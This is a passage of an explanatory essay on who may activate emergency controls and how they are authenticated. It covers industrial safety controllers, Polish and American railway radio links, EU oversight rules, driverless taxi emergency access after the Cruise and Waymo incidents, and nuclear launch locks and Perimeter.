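The American *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), cited earlier for its advice on fences, also advises against hampering local emergency actions. Its Appendix F adapts NIST's general list of security controls to industrial systems, and attaches this advice to IA-2, the control on user authentication.

The component standard and the American guide both limit the exception to *local* actions, so neither justifies leaving a remote stop without authentication.

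### A lock on changing the system

An emergency system that anyone may activate should still restrict who can alter it. In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, an attack that ISAGCA lists as notable. They tried to reprogram the controllers, which were there to shut the plant down in an emergency, but their intrusion triggered a shutdown that led the owner to discover them.

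The controllers had a physical key switch that could have blocked reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. Requiring a key for reprogramming makes sense because engineers do it during planned work, when an hour's delay does little harm, and because a hidden change could disable the protection for everyone on the site. The shutdown function itself still has to work without a key.

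### Stopping trains by radio

Poland's railways have an emergency signal called Radiostop. A driver who sees a person on the track, or a dispatcher who notices two trains on a collision course, can broadcast it, and trains within range brake automatically. Broadcasting saves time in an emergency because the sender does not have to know which trains are nearby or call each one. The older analogue version of Radiostop has no authentication.

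On the evening of 25 August 2023, somebody broadcast the signal near Szczecin, in northwestern Poland, when there was no emergency. More than 20 passenger and freight trains stopped. Other false signals halted trains elsewhere in the country that weekend. Some of the broadcasts reportedly included the Russian national anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin, and Poland's security services joined the investigation. Police in Białystok, in the northeast, arrested two Polish men, one of them a police officer.

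PKP Polskie Linie Kolejowe, which runs the tracks, said passengers had not been in danger. Traffic near Szczecin resumed within hours. At the time, Poland planned to move its railways to GSM-R, a digital radio network that authenticates its users, by 2025.

The false signals were only a nuisance, because the trains stopped as designed. If one broadcast delayed 20 trains by an hour and each carried 150 people, the passengers lost 3,000 hours in total. By comparison, a head-on collision near Szczekociny in southern Poland killed 16 people in 2012. Switching Radiostop off until the new network was ready would have ended the false stops, but it would also have left drivers without a quick way to prevent some collisions.

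Sudden stops carry some risk, though. Standing passengers may fall, and people stranded too long on a train sometimes climb down onto the track. Frequent false signals could also lead crews to doubt real ones.

### The link between the two ends of a freight train

Long American freight trains once had a crew member in a caboose at the back. Since the 1980s, most railways have replaced the caboose with an end-of-train device, a box on the last wagon that reports the brake pressure to the locomotive by radio. On most main-line trains, the driver can also use the device to apply the brakes from the rear. This can stop a train whose brake pipe is blocked partway along, when a command from the locomotive alone might not reach the wagons behind the blockage.

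On 10 July 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that this link has no adequate authentication. The receiver can check whether a message arrived intact but not whether it came from the right locomotive. According to the advisory, an attacker could send brake commands that suddenly stop the train or cause its brakes to fail. CISA rated the weakness 8.1 out of 10 for severity and said it knew of no attack that had used it. The flaw is in the protocol, so it affects equipment from every manufacturer that follows the protocol.

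Neil Smith, one of the two researchers CISA credited, said he had reported the problem in 2012, long before the advisory, and that the Association of American Railroads, the industry body responsible for the protocol, had treated it as theoretical. CISA's Chris Butera said the industry had known about the weakness for more than a decade. He said an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, specialised equipment and detailed knowledge of the protocol, which makes widespread attacks less likely.

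That reply is reasonable about scale but less reassuring about a single train. The Polish broadcasts show that people will stop trains for little apparent gain when they can. The American weakness could also be more serious, because the brakes might fail and H, the harm from each wrongful activation, could then include a derailment. The association is working on new equipment and a new protocol, but Smith expected the replacement to begin in 2027 at the earliest, so at the end of 2026 railways still depend on the old link.

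### Who can reach the control

A factory's stop button and the Polish signal are both open, but to very different groups. Only someone in the building can press the button. They had to get past the gate, other workers may see them, and they can stop only the machine in front of them. But someone sending a radio command may be outside the fence, unseen, and able to stop 20 trains at once.

In the earlier formula, radio raises W, the number of wrongful attempts, because more people can make one. It also raises H when one message reaches many machines. Suppose one person in 100,000 would misuse an emergency stop in a given year if they had the chance. A button that 200 employees can reach would be misused about once in 500 years, while a signal that anyone in a region of a million people could send would be misused ten times a year. The second figure is probably too high, because real misuse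 takes equipment and effort, but the good record of open buttons does not show that an open radio stop is safe.

### Checking the radio instead of the person

A locomotive's radio can authenticate itself, so a driver who sees a car on the crossing should not have to enter a password. The railway installs a secret key in each radio, and the radio attaches proof of that key to every message. The driver still presses one button, and the check takes a fraction of a second.

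Authentication of this kind barely raises D, the loss from delay. It also keeps q low, since the people who need to send the signal are already beside an authorised radio. Lockouts can still happen when the equipment fails or the keys are out of date. For example, a locomotive borrowed from another railway might not have the right key when its driver needs to send the signal.

Giving every radio the same key makes borrowing easier, but one stolen radio then exposes the whole network. ISA notes that groups of industrial protection devices commonly share keys because they have to act together. Separate keys limit the damage from a theft but give the railway more records to maintain. A railway also has to test whether a stop still works after a key expires.

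Wireless crane controls often use a different method, in which the handheld controller sends a continuous signal and the crane stops if the signal disappears. Designers can authenticate the signal that permits movement, so a stop needs no valid message. A flat battery, a dropped controller or an attacker jamming the signal stops the crane, but jamming cannot make it move.

The same rule would be impractical for trains, which lose radio contact in tunnels and valleys. If the end-of-train link fails during a journey, American rules generally let the train continue at no more than 30 miles per hour until the crew restores the link. The lower speed shortens the stopping distance without stranding the train where it lost the signal.

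### What European law will require

In December 2026 most new machinery sold in the European Union still has to meet the Machinery Directive of 2006. The directive requires emergency stops on most machines, and releasing the stop must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. Two newer laws deal more directly with machines that make their own decisions, but their requirements for these machines do not apply yet.

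| Rules | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive | A new factory press | Until 19 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | A new warehouse robot | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for listed high-risk uses | An AI safety component in a power network | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14, for AI in certain regulated products | An AI safety component in a lift | From 2 August 2028 |

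The last two dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. In May 2026, the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The agreement also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. AI requirements for machinery are to come through the Machinery Regulation instead, so Article 14 will not directly govern the warehouse robot.

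Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe-state requirement matters in cases like the Hokuriku Tunnel, where stopping immediately was the mistake.

The law gives the power to stop the system to the people whom the organisation using it has assigned to oversee it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority. ISO's button, by contrast, is for whoever sees the danger first. Article 14 does not prevent a provider from giving bystanders a stop as well, but it does not require one, and an overseer at a distant desk may notice an injury later than a bystander would.

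The Machinery Regulation, which does not cover trains, sets more specific rules for autonomous mobile machines such as driverless quarry trucks. Where such a machine needs a remote supervisor, that person must receive information from it and be able to stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. Makers must also protect safety-related controls against accidental and deliberate corruption, including through remote connections. A radio stop with no authentication would be hard to justify under that requirement.

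The regulation allows these remote actions only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. The condition makes sense for starting or moving a truck, since somebody may be standing in front of it, but it is harder to justify for stopping one. If the camera fails while the truck is heading towards a group of workers, the supervisor has more reason to stop it, yet a system that applied the condition literally would block the stop command. Automatic braking when the video link drops would solve this, unless stopping there would be dangerous.

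## Driverless taxis: what passengers and emergency crews may command

Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 3,000 driverless taxis in the United States in March 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Stopping a factory machine usually makes it harmless, but a taxi that stops in the street can block an ambulance, and it has no driver to move it. Emergency crews therefore sometimes need to move the taxi themselves, but a control that lets them do so could also help a thief steal it.

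### Who can stop the car and who can move it

This section draws mostly on Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), written for police and fire crews, and on Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees driverless passenger services.

| Who | What they can do | Identity check | If nobody can reach Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
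| Passenger | Ask the car to pull over, call support, get out | Being in the car or having the rider's app | Can still get out |
| Anyone beside a stopped car | Open a door, which keeps the car from driving itself | None | Still works |
| Police officer or firefighter | Ask staff to keep the car still or allow manual driving | Name and agency, and proof if staff ask for it | No manual driving; the crew must tow or push the car |
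| Remote staff | Advise the car, give it a new task, allow manual driving | Waymo's own staff controls | Cannot help |

Waymo advises passengers in a stuck car to stay seated with their belts on, but lets them get out. Support staff call the car when its software detects an interrupted trip, and passengers can call support through the screen or the app. The wait to reach support depends on how many other people are calling. During a power cut in December 2025, one passenger tried to get through for about three minutes, then gave up and walked, according to Transport Topics (2025).

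Police and fire crews have their own telephone line, which Waymo staffs at all hours. A code on the car's front windows connects a mobile phone to this line. The steering wheel has "disengage" buttons, but pressing one only starts a call to Waymo's staff. The caller gives a name and agency and asks for manual mode. The gear selector, parking brake and power button do not respond until the staff allow it.

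The guide does not specify what proof of identity staff may ask for. A caller could easily invent a name and a fire station. Staff could look for a fire engine through the car's cameras to check both the caller's identity and whether there is an emergency.

The car also recognises police and fire vehicles by their appearance, sirens and lights. It pulls over when one behind it flashes its lights, and it responds to the usual hand signals. Someone with a convincing uniform or light bar could therefore probably stop the car, but could not drive it away. As with factory machines, almost anyone can stop the car, but restarting it is restricted.

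If a crew cannot reach Waymo, the guide allows them to clear the road by "appropriate means" and warns that this will probably damage the sensors. A crew can also cut the cables of the car's 12-volt battery. This keeps the car from driving off but makes it harder to move, because the gear selector needs the battery to shift out of Park.

Remote staff have less control than many people imagine. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a California Department of Motor Vehicles regulation, distinguishes a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time, from a remote assistant, who gives the car information or a new task. The staff who answer requests from Waymo's cars are remote assistants. If the connection fails, the car has to operate without them. Waymo says its cars can stop safely without human help, but a car that stops safely for its passengers may still block a fire engine.

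### Cruise: a pull-over with a woman under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the taxi began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath, as Fortune (2024) reports. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached about 7 miles per hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

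General Motors commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software had failed to locate the woman and had misidentified both the part of the car that hit her and the car's own position. Without these errors, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there.

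Remote staff had almost no chance to prevent the dragging. At a steady 7 miles per hour, the car would have covered the 20 feet in about two seconds, but it started from rest and braked to a stop, so the movement probably lasted about four. One side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and someone watching it might have recognised the danger. But they would have had to open the right view, understand it and send a command within those four seconds. Some drivers in the simulator experiment described earlier needed far longer just to take back the wheel.

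Pulling over after a minor collision is normally sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. But it is only sensible if nobody is under the car or caught on it. If someone is, the farther the car moves, the worse their injuries become.

If, hypothetically, staying in the lane injured someone once in 1,000 collisions and moving with a person underneath always did, the car should pull over only when its software estimates a probability above 99.9% that nobody is underneath. A pedestrian had been in front of the Cruise car a moment earlier and the software could no longer locate her, which was reason enough for the car to stay still.

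The test should also continue while the car moves. A wheel that turns less freely than expected, or a camera image that suddenly shows a leg, is a reason to stop halfway, even if the first check found nothing. Cruise's software moved the car when it should have stayed put. The train crew in the Hokuriku Tunnel made the opposite mistake, but both followed a safety routine in a situation its designers had not planned for.

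Waymo's guide describes a simpler response to a collision. The car brakes to a full stop and notifies staff, who call 911 if necessary.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise's own reporting made the consequences much worse. The day after the collision, its staff met regulators and city officials. Cruise says they played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but did not mention it aloud. In early communications with some regulators, the company reported only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman.

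The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to deceive the regulators in those meetings. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that Cruise did mention the dragging in its 30-day report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. By then Cruise's credibility may already have suffered.

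The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, according to Luu's condensed version of the law firm's report. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere and that its chief executive and other senior managers resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

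These payments totaled about $2.1 million, all for incomplete or false reporting, not for the dragging. Regulators have good reason to punish such reporting severely, because when there is no driver to question, they depend on the company's video and data to learn what the car did.

### The power cut: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes the software put a human in the loop. The car sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it could cross, and waited for an answer.

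The system kept up with requests for about five hours. Around 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers took longer to arrive, and cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

| Noon to 11 p.m. on 20 December | Number |
|---|---|
| Waymo cars that drove in the affected area | 829 |
| Stops of two minutes or more | 1,593 |
| Share of those stops that ended with the car driving on by itself | Over 96% |
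| Cars that emergency crews moved by hand | 2 |

KQED and the county's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both give the second figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The figure actually counts stops, about two for each car in the area, and includes some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) adds that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

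Despite these averages, some delays were serious. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's special line 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

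A simple queue shows how a modest overload can cause this. Waymo had 70 remote assistants at the time of the hearing. If all 70 are working and each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If the cars send 130 a minute, few wait long. If they send 160, a seventh more than the assistants can handle, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait more than two minutes.

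Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another, so staff might have had to free one particular car before another could move. An assistant who helps each car separately may not know which one to free first.

Asking a human for confirmation works well when cars run into trouble at different times, because a small staff can serve a large fleet. A power cut makes hundreds of cars request confirmation at the same moment, and it may also cut their connection to the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage it covered also knocked out mobile phone networks. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

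That seems right, although the software's rule for when to request confirmation was part of the problem. Waymo said it had introduced these requests out of caution early on, when it had far fewer cars, and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

### What Waymo changed, and the next jam

Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there get more information about the outage and send fewer requests. An alarm also warns staff when questions about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. The company said it had revised its staffing for major incidents, given emergency-line staff more training, and begun to sort problems by urgency.

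Fewer confirmations shorten queues but also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake at a dark intersection. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the assistants used to stop a car from crossing when it shouldn't. Waymo could count those cases, which would help regulators judge the change.

The remedies were also aimed at dark traffic lights, but the next big failure had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses. Mayor Lurie asked the state to make companies prove their cars can handle large crowds before deploying them. The city has little authority over driverless cars.

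Staff at the Public Utilities Commission also asked Waymo for more information about keeping riders safe during disruptions, and the company supplied it in May 2026, according to CPUC (2026).

### California's rules since July 2026

The DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, partly to carry out a state law passed in 2024. The main duties towards emergency crews began on 1 July. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets them out for companies whose driverless cars weigh less than 10,001 pounds:

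| Duty | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Emergency telephone line | Staff who can see the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds |
| Two-way voice link at the car | An official must reach such staff within 30 seconds |
| Moving the car | Staff must be able to immobilise it, let an official move it, or move it as the official directs |
| Order to clear an emergency zone | The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes |
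| Notice of a traffic violation | The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent |

The dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, 106 times the new limit. But the limit applies only to answering the call. The regulation sets no deadline for then checking the caller's identity, finding the car and getting it to move, so a company could answer every call in 20 seconds and still leave a fire engine waiting for ten minutes.

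The two-minute rule has a similar gap. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the announcement of the rules, says that any driverless car inside the zone "must exit". The regulation requires the company to issue the instruction within two minutes. It doesn't require the cars to be gone by then, which would be impossible for a car in gridlock. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the DMV chose this wording after comments that its draft went further than the law.

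Dispatchers, police officers and firefighters can all order a zone cleared, and can send the order by any common means. When an agency wants to start sending these orders, the company has 30 business days to explain how. That gives them time to agree on a way to recognise genuine messages, though the rule does not prescribe one. A forged order would mostly send taxis on detours, but one covering the whole city centre could shut down the service there. A company therefore has reason to check an order for a large zone more carefully than one for a single burning building.

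Companies must monitor the connection to each car continuously, use a redundant communications network and describe what happens if the connection fails, but the regulation does not require a particular response. Both 30-second limits depend on a working network, so a long power cut or an earthquake could make them impossible to meet when crews have the most cars to move.

Because a driverless car has no driver to ticket, an officer who sees one run a red light can write the company a notice of the violation and leave it with the registration papers, which Waymo keeps at the front sun visors. The regulation attaches no fine to the notice, but the DMV can respond to a pattern of violations by reducing the company's fleet, hours or area, or by suspending its permit. The company can also correct the fault in every car it runs, whereas a ticket may make one human driver more careful.

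### Should firefighters have their own control?

San Francisco's fire department logged about 50 written reports of interference by driverless cars from the start of 2023 to early August, according to the city's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). Patrick Rabbitt, the department's deputy chief of operations, said at the March 2026 hearing that crews cannot always reach Waymo by phone, and that even when they do, remote staff sometimes cannot move the car and firefighters have to move it themselves. The day before the hearing, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

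A crew could use a control in the car without calling anyone, which would solve the telephone problem. It would work in a power cut, and the person using it could see the street. California does not require one. The DMV's announcement lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" among the new requirements, but the regulation lets companies choose whether to install an override. Any override they do install must let police and firefighters move the car.

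The objection to emergency manual controls is that access rarely stays limited to the intended users. If one key fitted every taxi, each fire engine in the city would need a copy, and a single theft would expose the whole fleet, as with a shared railway radio key. A thief might also take a car with a passenger asleep in the back. Waymo (2024) says it developed "secure protocols" for emergency manual control after research with emergency officials in San Francisco and Phoenix.

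The acceptable number of thefts depends on how much harm blocked streets cause. Suppose one blocked ambulance in 100 leads to a death, and one stolen taxi in 1,000 does, perhaps in a police chase. The override then saves lives on balance as long as it causes fewer than ten thefts for every ambulance it frees. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a few stolen cars would not be enough reason to reject the firefighters' position, though frequent thefts or a few kidnappings might be.

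Limiting what the override can do would help more than stronger authentication. A crew needs to move the car only a short distance to clear the way for a fire engine. The override could let them move it at walking pace for up to 50 metres, while sounding an alarm and sending video to the company. This would be of little use to a thief, and a passenger could get out. A heart implant can safely respond to a magnet without authentication for much the same reason. A taxi with no steering wheel would need another simple control, such as a handset that moves it slowly forwards or backwards.

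The company could keep the power to refuse, as pilots do with the cockpit door. A firefighter would press the button, and staff would have 30 seconds to object. If nobody answered, the car would unlock for its 50 metres. The wrong person could do little harm with this access, unlike with access to a cockpit, so the car could safely unlock whenever the network failed.

Firefighters want to be able to move these cars, but they don't want to do it routinely. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, complained at the hearing that her colleagues were becoming "default roadside assistance". An easy override could make that worse, because a company that knows crews can clear its cars has less reason to pay for staff who answer the phone. California could require companies to provide the override and answer calls within 30 seconds, and charge them each time a crew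 has to move a car.

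## Nuclear weapons: launch codes and plans for when leaders are dead

Misuse of a taxi's manual override might kill one or two people, but a nuclear missile launched without orders could destroy a city, and the country it hit might fire hundreds back. In the expected-loss comparison, that harm outweighs almost any harm delay could cause, so nuclear weapons are the clearest case for authentication before activation.

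Nuclear weapons also pose the lockout problem in its hardest form. Only a few people may order a launch, and an enemy planning an attack has good reason to kill them first. Blair (2014) describes declassified American studies from the Cold War that all concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill America's political and military leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. According to the National Park Service, Bruce Blair served in the Air Force in the early 1970s as an underground launch officer for 10 Minuteman missiles, with backup responsibility for 40 more.

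### Always and never

Weapons designers must make a nuclear weapon that always works when someone with the authority orders its use and never works at any other time, a requirement known as *always/never*. Meeting either half makes the other harder to meet, because a lock that stops a rogue officer can also stop a loyal one who has lost contact with headquarters. When American officials first discussed such locks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness.

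For a large arsenal, a missile launching without an order is worse than one failing to launch when ordered. A single unordered launch may destroy a city, but if 100 of 1,000 missiles fail to launch when ordered, the other 900 are still enough to deter almost anyone. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites a Soviet document suggesting that only about 15% of the country's mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

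A strict lock is therefore easy to accept if it locks out only a few missiles at a time. Commanders had more reason to fear a single event that would disable all 1,000 missiles at once, such as the death of everyone who could release the codes.

"Never" also covers accidents, which no code prevents. Blair (2015) quotes a 1962 crew manual for the Minuteman, a missile kept in an underground silo. According to the manual, one kind of alarm meant that about half the conditions for launch had been satisfied, and one more error or fault could start the countdown. Recalibrating the missile would prevent a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the only plan was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope it would fall in and crush the missile.

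Retaliation also differs from the rescues in earlier sections. A passenger who starts Autoland saves the people aboard, but firing back does not restore cities that have already been destroyed. Countries threaten retaliation mainly to deter an attack. The harm from a lockout therefore depends largely on whether the enemy expects one.

### Locks for weapons in Europe

The United States introduced coded locks mainly because of its allies. By 1960 it kept nuclear weapons at bases across Western Europe, some of them on aircraft that allied pilots would fly. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked whether the country had legally "lost possession" of those weapons, according to a National Security Archive text that OpEdNews reposted. They also worried that a front-line commander about to be overrun might fire without asking anyone.

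On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy "appropriate devices" for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for both American and allied forces (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). The devices became known as Permissive Action Links (PALs), a name that officials hoped would appease the military because it sounded less restrictive than an earlier one.

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, so neither a thief nor a guard can set the weapon off without the code. In a talk on the history of these locks, Bellovin (2004) says they are meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists, allies, and American troops who go rogue or act under pressure. One weapons designer suggested that bypassing a PAL would be extremely difficult.

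The lock does not stop a mistaken or reckless order from someone entitled to give it, just as the cockpit door did not protect passengers from the Germanwings co-pilot.

*For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos*, a popular account from Today I Found Out, says that commanders worried less about a few soldiers launching without permission than about being left with weapons nobody could fire, because an attack might wipe out command centres or communication lines.

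One remedy is to give more people the authority and the codes. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He also wrote that the military in both countries held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, contrary to the common belief that only the president had them.

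*Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that the United States also kept a command aircraft in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990, with a crew that could order missile launches if the command centres on the ground were gone. Arrangements like these make a lockout much less likely, but each additional person with launch authority could misuse it.

### Eight zeros

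Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles on American soil, although popular accounts often suggest that it did. Those missiles had their own lock, which used a code set with eight small wheels on a panel in the underground launch centre. The crew's keys could not launch the missiles unless the panel had first sent them the right code.

In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) reports that Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, told him he had believed these locks worked as intended. But Blair claims that the code was 00000000 until 1977 and that every crew knew it.

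The Air Force denied this in a document for Congress, saying that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair replied in 2015 by quoting the Air Force's own papers. The 1973 manual says that the wheels will normally be set to zeros, and its launch checklist has no step for entering a different code. The 1978 manual adds that step. Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, wrote in its official history for 1977 that it needed to remove the code from the launch centre, so that the crew would have to receive it with a launch order.

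The official history is the strongest of these documents because it shows where the code was before the change. A lock does not restrain a crew that already has what it needs to open it, whatever the digits are. This would be true even if, as the Air Force might argue, eight zeros were the panel's resting position and not a code.

Until then, the main safeguard against a rogue officer was a rule that two qualified people had to be present and watch each other. Unlike the cockpit rule, it was meant to stop either from acting alone. Blair says that crews regularly broke it by sleeping on duty. The command then decided to let one officer nap so that it could manage with fewer crews, and introduced real codes to make up for the weaker rule.

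From 1977 the crew needed a code from outside to launch. This protected better against a rogue crew but raised the risk of a lockout, because the crew could not launch if nobody outside was alive to send the code or if the message did not get through.

### Letters of last resort

Britain's nuclear missiles are on submarines, and at least one armed submarine has been on patrol at all times since 1969. The crew checks that a launch order is genuine, but can fire the missiles without a code from outside. Several crew members have to cooperate to fire them, but if enough of them conspired, they could launch without a genuine order.

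The Royal Navy resisted such locks in the 1960s, partly because it was insulted by the suggestion that its senior officers might disobey orders. A better argument against the locks is that few outsiders could ever reach the controls of a submerged submarine, so a lock would add protection only against the crew. Radio contact with a submarine is also difficult even in peacetime, and if an attack destroyed the government, there might be nobody left to send a code.

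Each new prime minister prepares for that possibility by writing a letter by hand to the commander of each of the four missile submarines. The letters stay in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. A commander may open the letter only after establishing that the British state no longer functions and that nobody with authority can be reached. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

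The contents of the prime minister's letters to submarine commanders are secret. The options are thought to include retaliating, not retaliating, placing the submarine under an ally's command, and leaving the choice to the commander. An enemy therefore cannot be sure that Britain won't retaliate, even if the prime minister has ordered the commander not to.

The letter allows authentication to take place before the emergency. The prime minister gives the instruction while alive and easy to identify, so the commander later has to judge only whether the conditions for opening the letter have been met. That judgement is hard to make on a submarine, because for a while it can be difficult to tell a faulty radio from the destruction of the country.

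### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union also faced a lockout problem. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that in today's Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase that can send permission to use nuclear weapons, and the missile forces need a code from at least two of them. This protects against one reckless leader, but an attack that killed two of the three would leave the survivor unable to give permission.

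Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, is a backup for such an attack. Much of what is public about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who helped to perfect it and later spoke to Western researchers. The journalist David Hoffman, writing in West Hawaii Today (2012), says that it went on combat duty in 1985. On the account that Yarynich gave Thompson, it works in these steps:

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis.
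2. Sensors look for the ground tremors, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they detect an explosion, the equipment tests whether any link to the General Staff's war room still works.
4. If a link works, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because living leaders can give their own orders.
5. If every link is dead, authority to launch passes to the duty crew in a deep bunker.
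6. If the crew orders a launch, rockets take off and radio the order to the missiles that have survived.

Blair describes a test on 13 November 1984, which American intelligence tracked without at first understanding its purpose. A command rocket flew from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, and relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. In a war, he wrote, the command rockets would fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, and the missiles would launch without help from their local crews.

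Switching on the system serves the same purpose as the British letter. According to Blair, this sends part of the code that unlocks the missiles to a radio station near Moscow. The leaders have therefore authenticated themselves before any attack, and the crew in the bunker doesn't need a password from them if they are killed.

### Does a person still decide?

Accounts differ on how much the crew decides. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. Yarynich told Thompson that Perimeter was never fully autonomous, and that the high command had rejected earlier designs that would have launched without people. He stressed that the people in the bunker "can" launch if all the conditions are met, which means they can also decline.

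Podvig (2006), in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, goes further and calls Perimeter just a communication system with no automatic response. He cites a 1985 Soviet document in which a senior party official, Oleg Belyakov, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system had not received enough attention. The complaint would make little sense if the country already had such a system. Podvig is more cautious in his 2025 paper, where he writes that nobody outside knows how much autonomy the reserve command post would have, but that the system never operated in an automatic mode.

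Yarynich's version deserves more weight than Blair's early one because Yarynich knew the bunkers firsthand. Hoffman also reports that Yarynich was a source for Blair's article, so the two accounts are not independent. Crews probably had a choice, at least in Soviet times.

A crew's choice is worth less if the crew has little to base it on. Thompson asked whether any officer would refuse to launch if he were alone underground with a checklist and signs that his country had been destroyed. Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

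Perimeter's present state is even less certain. In 2009, ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported it was still in place but on lower alert. The commander of Russia's missile forces, General Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in a 2011 interview that it existed and was on combat duty. Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed report that its central component now uses artificial intelligence, but adds that its characteristics are unknown. Yarynich believed engineers were continually upgrading it, so his description from the 1980s may no longer hold.

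### The case for a dead hand

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a way "to avoid a tragic mistake". After the United States put accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. Leaders who feared they would soon be dead had a reason to launch at once, even if the warning was ambiguous. Instead, they could switch on Perimeter and wait. If the radar had picked up a flock of geese, nothing would explode and the system would stand down.

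On this view, the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders. That would help explain why it stayed secret, since a system meant to deter Americans would work only if they knew about it. Yarynich still told Hoffman that the secrecy was "utter stupidity", because publicity would have let Perimeter deter an enemy as well.

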